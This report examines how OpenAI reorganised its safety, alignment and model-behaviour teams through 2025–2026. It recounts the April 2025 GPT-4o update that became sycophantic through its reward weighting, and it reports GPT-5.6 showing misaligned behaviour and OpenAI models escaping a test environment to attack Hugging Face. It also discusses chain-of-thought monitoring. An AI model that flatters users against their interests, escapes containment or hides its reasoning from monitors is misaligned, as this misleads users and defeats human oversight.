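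徐 wrote that Achiam's new title was a promotion in name only. That is a matter of opinion, and Infobae reported a similar view, that the job was more symbolic than functional. 徐 also wrote that Achiam no longer had a veto over actual business, which implies that he once had one, but there is no public evidence that he did. In his note, Altman gave Achiam access to the chief executive and a broad subject, but no stated power to stop anything.

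Achiam hoped that he and Pruet would publish an essay about every two weeks. That would have meant about ten between his appointment and early July, but it is unclear how many appeared. The rest of his public record as chief futurist consists largely of conversations. In April he took part in an OpenAI Forum event with Altman (OpenAI, 2026). In a podcast, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he and Jaffee discussed AI's growing ability to find security flaws faster than people can repair them. By then he thought society might already have entered an age of AGI without fully recognising it. In February he had expected people to look back within a couple of years and decide that they had crossed that line.

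Achiam held the post for only about five months, after more than eight years at the company. 徐 reported on 9 July 2026, citing posts on X, that Achiam had announced his departure. The podcast went online on 4 August and still introduced him as OpenAI's chief futurist, perhaps because he had recorded it earlier. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) later listed his exit alongside those of several other executives. Neither 徐 nor Axios reported any reason from Achiam himself, so there is no good basis for calling his departure a protest, a dismissal or a consequence of the team's closure.

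### Did Strategic Futures take over the work?

As Achiam was leaving, OpenAI set up another small team to think about the long-term effects of AI. Its head, Dean Ball, a former senior AI policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, started on 6 July. 徐 describes this as OpenAI replacing an idealist from the safety camp with a political operator who can help it influence regulation. The timing gives this interpretation some support, but the article relies on unnamed observers for the interpretation and does not document any transfer of staff or projects.

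Ball's plans were public before the reports of Achiam's exit. He told Axios on 18 June that he would lead a new team called Strategic Futures (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). In *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that OpenAI had approached him about the role after he had spent a few months thinking about joining a leading AI company. He does not mention Mission Alignment or Achiam in that post or in the team's launch post on OpenAI's website.

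Ball's description of the team's remit resembles AGI Readiness more than Mission Alignment. It covers catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, effects on the labour market, and relations between AI companies, governments and society, much of which Brundage's team had worked on. Ball expects to help with proposals for legislation and with "internal governance", meaning how OpenAI makes its own decisions. He also expects to work with the technical staff, lawyers, executives and the Preparedness team. The internal governance work is closest to the job Altman described in 2024. Ball argues that AI companies' internal rules will be very important because the companies will shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about governing advanced AI.

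Achiam originally reported directly to Altman, whereas Ball's team, Strategic Futures, reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon*, a short biography, lists policy, legal affairs, risk, social impact research and personnel among Kwon's responsibilities. Ball is therefore one step further from the chief executive, but his manager runs several of the departments he would need to persuade. Kwon said he wanted Ball to "pressure-test and shape our thinking", which again describes an adviser.

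So far the team's published work is mostly about society at large. In the launch post of 20 August, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) asks how a free society should change to protect individual rights once AI becomes extremely powerful. He worries most about the concentration of power. Rulers have always needed many people to serve as soldiers and officials and to pay taxes, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power. If machines can fight, administer and produce most of the wealth, rulers may no longer need ordinary people, who could then lose their influence even if they continued to vote.

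Ball wants a balance in which no person, company or small group can dominate the rest. He does not think the solution is to spread AI's power as widely as possible, because that could let any malicious individual harm thousands of people. One of his principles is that an AI system's high-stakes actions should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, while people remain free to use AI anonymously in many other settings. He admits that his principles conflict to some extent. He also writes that no one company should control the economy, which would apply to OpenAI as well as its competitors, but the post does not discuss how OpenAI governs itself.

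Ball has more freedom to publish than Brundage felt he had. Posts on the team's blog represent only their authors' views, and Ball says OpenAI has no right to approve or edit what he writes in his newsletter, on X or in a forthcoming book. He accepts limits where lawsuits or confidential plans are involved, and expects to adjust his tone to the new job. This is a real concession by OpenAI, but it does not oblige anyone at the company to act on his advice.

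On the available evidence, Strategic Futures is not a formal successor to Mission Alignment. Nearly five months passed between Mission Alignment's closure and Ball's arrival to start Strategic Futures, and OpenAI has not announced a handover. OpenAI does now have a team whose stated remit includes the company's internal governance. But the team also has legislation and public debate to deal with, and it is not yet clear how much time it will spend on governance.

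### The mission interview

The task of making sure that employees understand the mission is now also part of recruitment. *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 5 October that some applicants would have an extra interview about how they would contribute to OpenAI's mission. The interviewer comes from outside the hiring team, and OpenAI is starting a programme to train and certify employees for the role. Interviewers will assess candidates' judgement and ability to weigh trade-offs. An OpenAI representative said there was no right answer and that scepticism and disagreement were welcome.

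Neither OpenAI nor Forlini connects the interview with Mission Alignment, but it is an example of the work that the spokesperson said would continue. OpenAI has roughly 8,000 employees and 830 open positions, so hiring could probably influence its culture more than a team of seven could through persuasion. The effect depends largely on whether interviewers pass candidates who doubt the company's approach, and it is too early to know whether they will. The pilot begins with applicants for marketing and human resources jobs, so it does not yet cover the people who will train OpenAI's models or decide when to release them.

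## Why was the Model Behavior team moved into post-training?

Model Behavior was the only one of the three teams that worked directly on making the models. TechBriefly credits it with work on every OpenAI model since GPT-4, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the team helped change the chatbot's voice from that of a "prudent robot" to that of a warm friend. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

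Joanne Jang, who founded the team, had earlier worked on the image generator DALL-E 2. Her job covered policy as well as tone. She introduced herself in the essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* as leading "model behavior & policy", and she explained to the public what OpenAI's models would refuse to do. When the company relaxed its rules on generating images with GPT-4o, she described a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a narrower focus on preventing real-world harm. Willison quotes the passage in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*.

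A computer can't judge sycophancy, political bias or a model's statements about its own consciousness the way it can check a sum. If a user asks ChatGPT whether it is conscious, a yes would encourage the people who already describe it as alive, while a flat no would treat an open question as settled. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, OpenAI decided to leave the question unanswered and called this the more responsible approach.

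Political bias is difficult for a similar reason, since people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can change. The model shouldn't guess a user's politics from hints in the conversation and adjust its facts to match. Doing so would be sycophantic as well as biased, which is one reason it made sense to give both problems to the same team.

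### How a written rule reaches the model

OpenAI sets out these rules in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The first draft, published on 8 May 2024, drew on internal documentation and the company's experience of designing model behaviour (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). StationLM's *OpenAI Podcast*, a summary of an episode about the document, credits Jang and John Schulman with starting the project, but it misspells several names, so it isn't a strong source. If it is right, the project was linked to post-training from the beginning, because Schulman had co-led that team before he left for Anthropic in August 2024, as NBC DFW reported.

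Users and developers can override the Model Spec's defaults but not its hard rules, such as refusing to help build a bomb. Avoiding sycophancy is a default, and so is being warm. Where the two conflict, OpenAI wants the model to be polite without telling white lies that would flatter users against their own interests.

In April 2025 a user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Under the rule against sycophancy, a model should answer more frankly, but OpenAI has to do a good deal of work after writing the rule before a model will follow it.

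Post-training begins with example answers written by people or existing models. If a user wants to sell soggy cereal, a good answer might kindly point out that few customers would pay for it, then suggest a cheap way to test the idea. The Model Spec includes a few such examples, most of which pair an answer that follows the Spec with one that doesn't. A team outside post-training can write examples, but it depends on the people running the training to use them.

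The scoring stage, called reinforcement learning, comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that one signal, which rewards honest and useful answers, gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering reply 0.5. User ratings give the frank reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. If user ratings have weight *w* and the other signal has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, the total scores are:

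- Frank reply: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.7 − 0.3*w*
- Flattering reply: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.5 + 0.3*w*

When *w* is 0.1, the frank reply scores 0.67 and the flattering reply scores 0.53. When *w* is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.62 to 0.58. The scores are equal when *w* is one third, and above that, training pushes the model towards flattery even though the rule against it remains unchanged in the Model Spec. A team that writes the rule but doesn't set the weights may not find out until it talks to the finished model.

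OpenAI then evaluates the candidate model. Staff run it on fixed sets of questions, check it for safety problems, and give it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people react to the new and old versions. Experienced model designers also spend time talking to it, in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior ran that check, so it had a say before release, but the check came late. If the team found a fault in the training, it needed post-training to fix the problem and needed whoever was deciding on the release to wait.

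A trained model can still break a rule in the Model Spec. OpenAI usually writes the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do, so training may not have caught up. No training process covers every situation, and a model can also learn to give the right answers for unintended reasons. It might learn to be frank about business plans but keep agreeing with users' theories about physics.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

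GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. By the spring of 2025, the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, treated the rate at which people returned each day or week as an important measure of success. For the April update, engineers built many versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

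HH combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its second public explanation, dated 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and didn't describe the primary signal.

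The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had appeared earlier that week and was simpler. In it, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The two explanations are consistent, because a thumbs-up records how someone feels when they read an answer, and people who follow bad advice usually find out later that it was bad.

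A member of Model Behavior said the team found before the release that HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. In OpenAI's milder account, staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but expert testers did not explicitly flag it in this update. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

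These accounts are more similar than they seem, since a tester could easily describe excessive praise as a problem of tone. It would help to know when the Slack channel began and who read it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team warned against the release, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose investigation it summarises, report only that the team disliked the model.

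OpenAI's leaders chose to trust good metrics over what the company called "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". The mistake is understandable. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimates that the company had perhaps hundreds of signals to check before a release, and many of them showed that the model had improved.

But the favourable user test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and testing. To catch the fault, OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy that did not depend on users' approval, and its release process had none. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the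 checks before release.

A test for sycophancy can be simple. A researcher can ask a model the same factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user confidently giving a wrong answer, and count how often the model changes its reply. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and that OpenAI was still working on its own when it released HH. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec already told the model not to be sycophantic when answering either subjective or objective questions.

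OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately about its absurd flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the damage quickly. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

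OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which was also too flattering. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly complained about. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding, so the default model was still too flattering, though less so than the version it had withdrawn.

The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these crises. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had failed to challenge his suicidal thoughts. Cases like these are why a model's readiness to agree counts as a safety problem, whatever the courts decide. In its second explanation, OpenAI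 acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

OpenAI promised to change how it releases models. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company tested for problems such as hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. It now committed to:

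- approving a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it
- blocking a launch on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B tests look good
- adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process
- letting some volunteers try a model earlier, in an "alpha" phase
- announcing even subtle updates, along with their known limitations

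This would have given Model Behavior's objections to HH much more weight. But OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether the team gained any formal say. The team still represented OpenAI publicly on the subject. After the rollback, Jang took questions on Reddit about ChatGPT's personality and sycophancy, as TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*.

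### The opposite complaint about GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

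Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o and released an update meant to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" without making it more sycophantic.

A model can in principle be warm without being sycophantic, just as a good teacher can be kind about a failed essay without passing it. But a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the model's kindness or its agreement. Some of the people who missed GPT-4o presumably missed having it tell them they were right.

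How often people return is no better as a guide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, so the finding doesn't show that heavy use harms them, but it does mean that a rise in daily use doesn't prove a model is good for people. The Model Spec includes a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site", but somebody still has to decide which time is beneficial.

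In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Altman announced the same month that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

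OpenAI also let users choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". It had argued in April that no single default could suit 500 million people a week. These options help with tone, but they don't settle how readily the default model should agree with people, and many users will never change the setting. Complaints also continued. When OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, which it presented as warmer and more conversational, it received more than 1,200 comments within hours. Most were sharply critical, and much of the anger was about safety controls, according to The Decoder.

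The people responsible for ChatGPT's personality therefore had to make it less agreeable and more likeable at the same time. In April OpenAI had gone too far in pleasing users, and in August some users complained that it had overcorrected. The second problem was easier for the company to notice, because its daily usage figures reflect people who stop using the product but not people who believe unearned praise.

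### Chen's memo and OAI Labs

Mark Chen wanted Model Behavior to work more closely with core model development. In the same month as the GPT-5 complaints, he sent the memo that moved the team under Max Schwarzer. KnowTechie's *OpenAI reshuffles AI personality team, starts new OAI Labs* claims the timing "isn't random" and points to the reaction to GPT-5. That is a reasonable guess, but the article relays the same TechCrunch report as TechBriefly and has no separate evidence about Chen's motives.

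OpenAI also had a business reason to bring personality closer to the centre of research. Several employees told The Information that gains in the model's intelligence no longer seemed to matter to most ChatGPT users. In earlier years, every big upgrade had caused a surge in use. If better reasoning no longer attracted people, the experience of talking to the model would matter more.

The April episode also suggests a technical reason. The trouble with HH started in the reward signals, but Model Behavior noticed it only in the finished candidate. Researchers inside Post Training could question a new signal when someone proposed it and build a grader to offset its effects before the main training run. Chen doesn't mention HH in his memo, as reported, but his explanation fits what went wrong.

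The merger did not obviously address the other failure in April, though, which was that the people deciding on the release heard about the testers' unease in time and released the model anyway. Better access to training reduces the number of bad candidate models, but it doesn't make anyone listen to warnings about the ones that get through.

Jang became general manager of OAI Labs instead of moving into post-training with her team. She reported to Chen, the head of research, and her task was "inventing and prototyping new interfaces for how people collaborate with AI". She told TechCrunch that she wanted to move beyond chat, which people now associate with companionship, and beyond agents, where the emphasis is on autonomy. She thought of AI systems as instruments for thinking, making and learning. Her new job took the person with the most experience of arguing about ChatGPT's manner away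 from that work.

### Did the work gain access or lose its voice?

The merger may have helped the researchers by letting them change the training themselves, which they couldn't do before. It may also have made them less independent, because they had been able to judge a model from outside and now worked under the manager responsible for producing it.

People outside Post Training still help decide what the models ought to do, through the Model Spec. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that any employee can comment on the document or propose a change. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from many functions approve the final version, with safety, policy and legal among those who weigh in. According to StationLM, Jason Wolfe of the Alignment team explained the document on OpenAI's podcast. This broad involvement counts against the most pessimistic version of the second reading,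 but only partly, since the Model Spec already had a good rule about sycophancy when HH was released.

The strongest evidence would be a series of sycophancy scores from before and after the merger. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, but GPT-5 came out the same month as the memo, so the merger can't explain the improvement. It is unclear whether the company has published such scores for its 2026 models. Its March account lists sycophancy among the subjects of separate, more targeted tests but gives no results.

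Model Spec Evals, which OpenAI released with the March account, is a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible, with a few examples for each. Newer models comply with the rules more often. OpenAI believes the improvement is real, though it attributes a small part of it to judging older models against newer policies. The company had already published some earlier evaluation prompts, as it noted in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, so outsiders can repeat at least part of the testing.

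The other measurement comes from *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, in which OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of answers falling short of the company's standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65 per cent. That is a large improvement in the kind of conversation that does the most harm. But it is weak evidence about everyday flattery, because a model may respond well to a person in crisis and still tell a healthy one that a poor business plan is brilliant.

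By June 2026, OpenAI was recruiting for a personality group within Agent Post-Training, the team that trains the models behind ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The group appears to be the closest current equivalent of Model Behavior, though OpenAI doesn't describe it as a successor. In the job advertisement *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality*, OpenAI says that personality means "much more than writing style or general likability" and includes understanding what users are trying to accomplish and handling disagreement honestly.

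The duties cover most of the steps for which a team outside post-training would depend on others. The researchers turn judgements about a model's behaviour into tests and graders, improve the reward models and work with the people who run the earlier stages of training. They can stay with a project from the first sign of a subtle fault until launch. If the job matches the description, a researcher who noticed the next HH could do much more than report that it felt off. The posting was still up in September under a slightly different title, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, and the advertised salary had risen from $295,000–$445,000 to $380,000–$500,000. OpenAI evidently doesn't regard this as marginal work, although competition for researchers may explain part of the increase.

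The same advertisement also shows the risk, because researchers in this group study which behaviours create "continued use" as well as trust and satisfaction. Continued use was one of the measures that made HH look like a success. The posting doesn't mention sycophancy, political bias, consciousness or the Model Spec, though honest disagreement covers some of the same ground as sycophancy. Work on political bias and consciousness may have moved elsewhere in the company or become less of a priority.

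A separate team, Model Policy, studied how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency. Its founder, Andrea Vallone, has since moved to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. OpenAI therefore still had expertise on people's attachment to ChatGPT outside Post Training after Model Behavior merged into it.

There is fairly good evidence that the merger gave the personality researchers better access to training, but little evidence about their independence, because they have not publicly opposed a release since then. Such a case would show whether they can still object when their own managers want to launch, and whether OpenAI keeps its promise to let qualitative evidence stop the launch of a model that users like.

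Both leaders named in Chen's memo soon left OpenAI. Schwarzer, by then vice president of research, announced in March 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to work on reinforcement learning (exchange4media, *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic*, 2026). He spoke warmly of OpenAI and did not mention the personality work. By July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* listed Jang among the prominent people who had left that year. It is unclear where she went, why she left or what became of OAI Labs.

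Less than a year after the memo, the researchers had lost their founder and the manager who took over from her. The work continued under a new name and OpenAI was hiring for it, so it depended less on one person than AGI Readiness had on Brundage. But neither advertisement names anyone in the position Jang held in April 2025, when she was head of model behaviour and answered the public's questions about ChatGPT's behaviour.

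## Was the turnover confined to these three teams?

OpenAI reorganised much of the rest of the company over the same period, including the groups that did alignment research and those that tested its models for severe risks. It also broke up teams unrelated to safety. If OpenAI regularly forms and dissolves small teams of every kind, the end of one that worked on AGI readiness is weaker evidence of how much the company values that work.

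### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team's task was to find ways to steer AI systems whose work human raters could no longer reliably judge. For example, raters may miss a flaw in a program that is too long and complicated for anyone to follow.

The company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The commitment ran over four years, according to Florida Money News' *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks*. Later accounts often shorten this to 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, which would have been a much bigger promise. If, hypothetically, the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

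Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned a couple of days later. Leike complained that the company was putting too few resources into preparing for what was coming, according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*. He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Bloomberg reported their team's dissolution the same day, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI folded the remaining members into its broader research.

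Altman replied publicly that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Fortune (2024) reported that the company announced a new Safety and Security Committee less than ten days after dissolving the team.

OpenAI broke up both Superalignment and AGI Readiness when their leaders left, instead of appointing successors. But Leike left because he thought the company had the wrong priorities, whereas Brundage said he had largely finished his work there. Superalignment is the clearest case of OpenAI closing a team whose main job was alignment research.

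### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026, in the same week that Achiam announced his departure, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), a Wired report, describes a memo in which Mark Chen told staff that these teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

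Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a public statement, he said safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

To illustrate Chen's argument, suppose a company used to spend six months preparing a release and now spends six weeks. A safety group that needs a month for its tests could once start late and still have time to fix problems. Now it has to start almost immediately, and it needs to know what the researchers are changing while they change it. If the group and the researchers report to different executives, any disagreement about priorities has to go further up the company to be settled.

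Chen had given much the same reason for merging Model Behavior into post-training eleven months earlier. This time he moved the company's safety teams in general, including those that test models before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports in general terms that critics argue a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay a product, than one that reports separately. It also calls this the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead.

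Glaese's background makes the change harder to interpret. OpenAI put its head of alignment in charge of the safety teams, rather than someone responsible for ChatGPT's growth, and she presumably understands their work better than most executives. But she is also responsible for research, so she may have to weigh a safety team's objection against the schedule of other people who report to her.

The work was at least as necessary as before. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that same week and said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones. Other senior people left at about the same time. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Axios also cited a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" among the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most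 powerful models.

Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to playing the drums in Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Its generous reading was that the industry is still immature and that where safety work is needed keeps changing as OpenAI learns how to build its products. It also raised the less generous possibility that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for this.

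Gizmodo and The Next Web both treat Mission Alignment as the successor to Superalignment, although the two teams did different work. Counting them as a single function that OpenAI abolished twice makes the timeline of departures show a stronger pattern than the facts support.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in October 2023. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos de su inteligencia* (2026) lists persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself or adapt without human help among the risks the team studied. The team also helped develop rules for testing and monitoring models as they became more capable. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead it.

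In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the report, OpenAI had made senior staff in existing teams responsible for separate areas, such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and Scandinaro was staying but would now work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. ETV Bharat received the same statement for its article *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

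Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro no longer led it. The Next Web left its article unchanged but added a note above it giving OpenAI's position. In the note, The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

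Both sides agree that the work continues and that different senior people lead it in different risk areas. They also seem to agree that Scandinaro was removed as head, though OpenAI's quoted statement doesn't mention him. They disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team.

This could partly be a disagreement over words. Three research leaders who report to the same executive might lead parts of one team or three separate teams, depending on whether they share staff, a budget and a plan. OpenAI did not say whether they do. We also don't know whether anyone below Jain is responsible for comparing the different risks and forming an overall view, as the head of Preparedness presumably did.

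The difference would matter more if the risk specialists now worked for the people whose models they assess. The Next Web originally reported that they were "inside the teams shipping the product", but OpenAI says their leaders are under its head of safety. If OpenAI is right, the specialists are still in the safety organisation, although Glaese, to whom Jain reported under the July arrangement, also runs research.

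Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, described a restructuring. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he said that more capable technology required "more robust" safeguards and that the changes would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. This sounds like more than replacing one manager, but he may have been referring to the whole July merger. Calcalist also calls AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment predecessors of Preparedness, but Mission Alignment can't be one, because Preparedness is about a year older.

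The timing caused some of the alarm. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Preparedness existed to anticipate that kind of event. In early August, after the team's reported closure, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities. The Next Web acknowledges that this sequence does not prove the reported closure and the slowdown were connected. The slowdown does show that somebody at OpenAI was still testing for severe risks and that the company acted on the results.

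The Financial Times also linked the change to Altman's instruction to staff to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT before OpenAI sold shares to the public. But none of the coverage quotes Altman calling preparedness a side quest. He gave the instruction to the whole company, and managers could have reorganised the team at the same time for other reasons.

### What happened later in 2026

Glaese still had the combined job in the autumn, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to the article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired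 them for raising safety concerns.

The three dispute this. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had supposedly mishandled, and that they shared nothing confidential with outsiders. Balesni and Korbak say the company cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the use of Signal was unapproved but not the only reason. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

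The researchers had been arguing that humans should be able to read AI models' reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can check it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Some newer designs might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Balesni proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose written reasoning humans can't see. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that keeping models open to this kind of monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

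The public evidence doesn't establish which account of these firings is right. They were not a reorganisation, but they do affect how many experienced safety researchers OpenAI has, and perhaps how freely the others speak. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise concerns, but he did not name them and has an obvious grievance.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has since permanently filled Heidecke's old job. In August its spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

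### Reorganisations outside safety

OpenAI reorganised robotics much as it did the safety teams. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company broke up its separate robotics team in November 2026. The researchers moved under Chen, and the people working on hardware and applications joined Brockman's part of the company. OpenAI said robotics was still part of its long-term strategy and that the change would speed up progress.

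OpenAI had expected robotics to build on research such as Sora, its video generator, but later concluded that its general models could handle robotics without a separate organisation. Ryan cites a simulation study by Nvidia in which an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8 per cent of tasks, against 51 per cent for the leading specialised models. If a general model does the job better, a team building a specialised one may be redundant. OpenAI has given no comparable technical explanation for closing Mission Alignment.

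OpenAI closed its robotics effort in 2020 and rebuilt it in 2024, so even a complete closure can be temporary. It has also cut back on images and video. Dataconomy reports that the teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E had limited resources and that OpenAI had wound down several projects unrelated to language. These changes followed Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025. OpenAI later shut down the Sora app.

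OpenAI even reorganised the group that secures its computing power, which is central to its work. Chris Malone, its head of data centres, left in August 2026 after 17 months. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports that by then OpenAI had moved him from reporting to Brockman to reporting to a vice president, and had divided his responsibilities among at least three people. Preparedness reportedly changed in a similar way, with several specialists taking over from one head.

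Malone's departure doesn't mean OpenAI had stopped caring about data centres, but the comparison is only partly reassuring. TechRadar also cites reports that the company was returning to plans to lease entire facilities instead of building its own. If those reports are right, OpenAI reorganised the group while changing what it wanted from it, and it could have done the same with safety.

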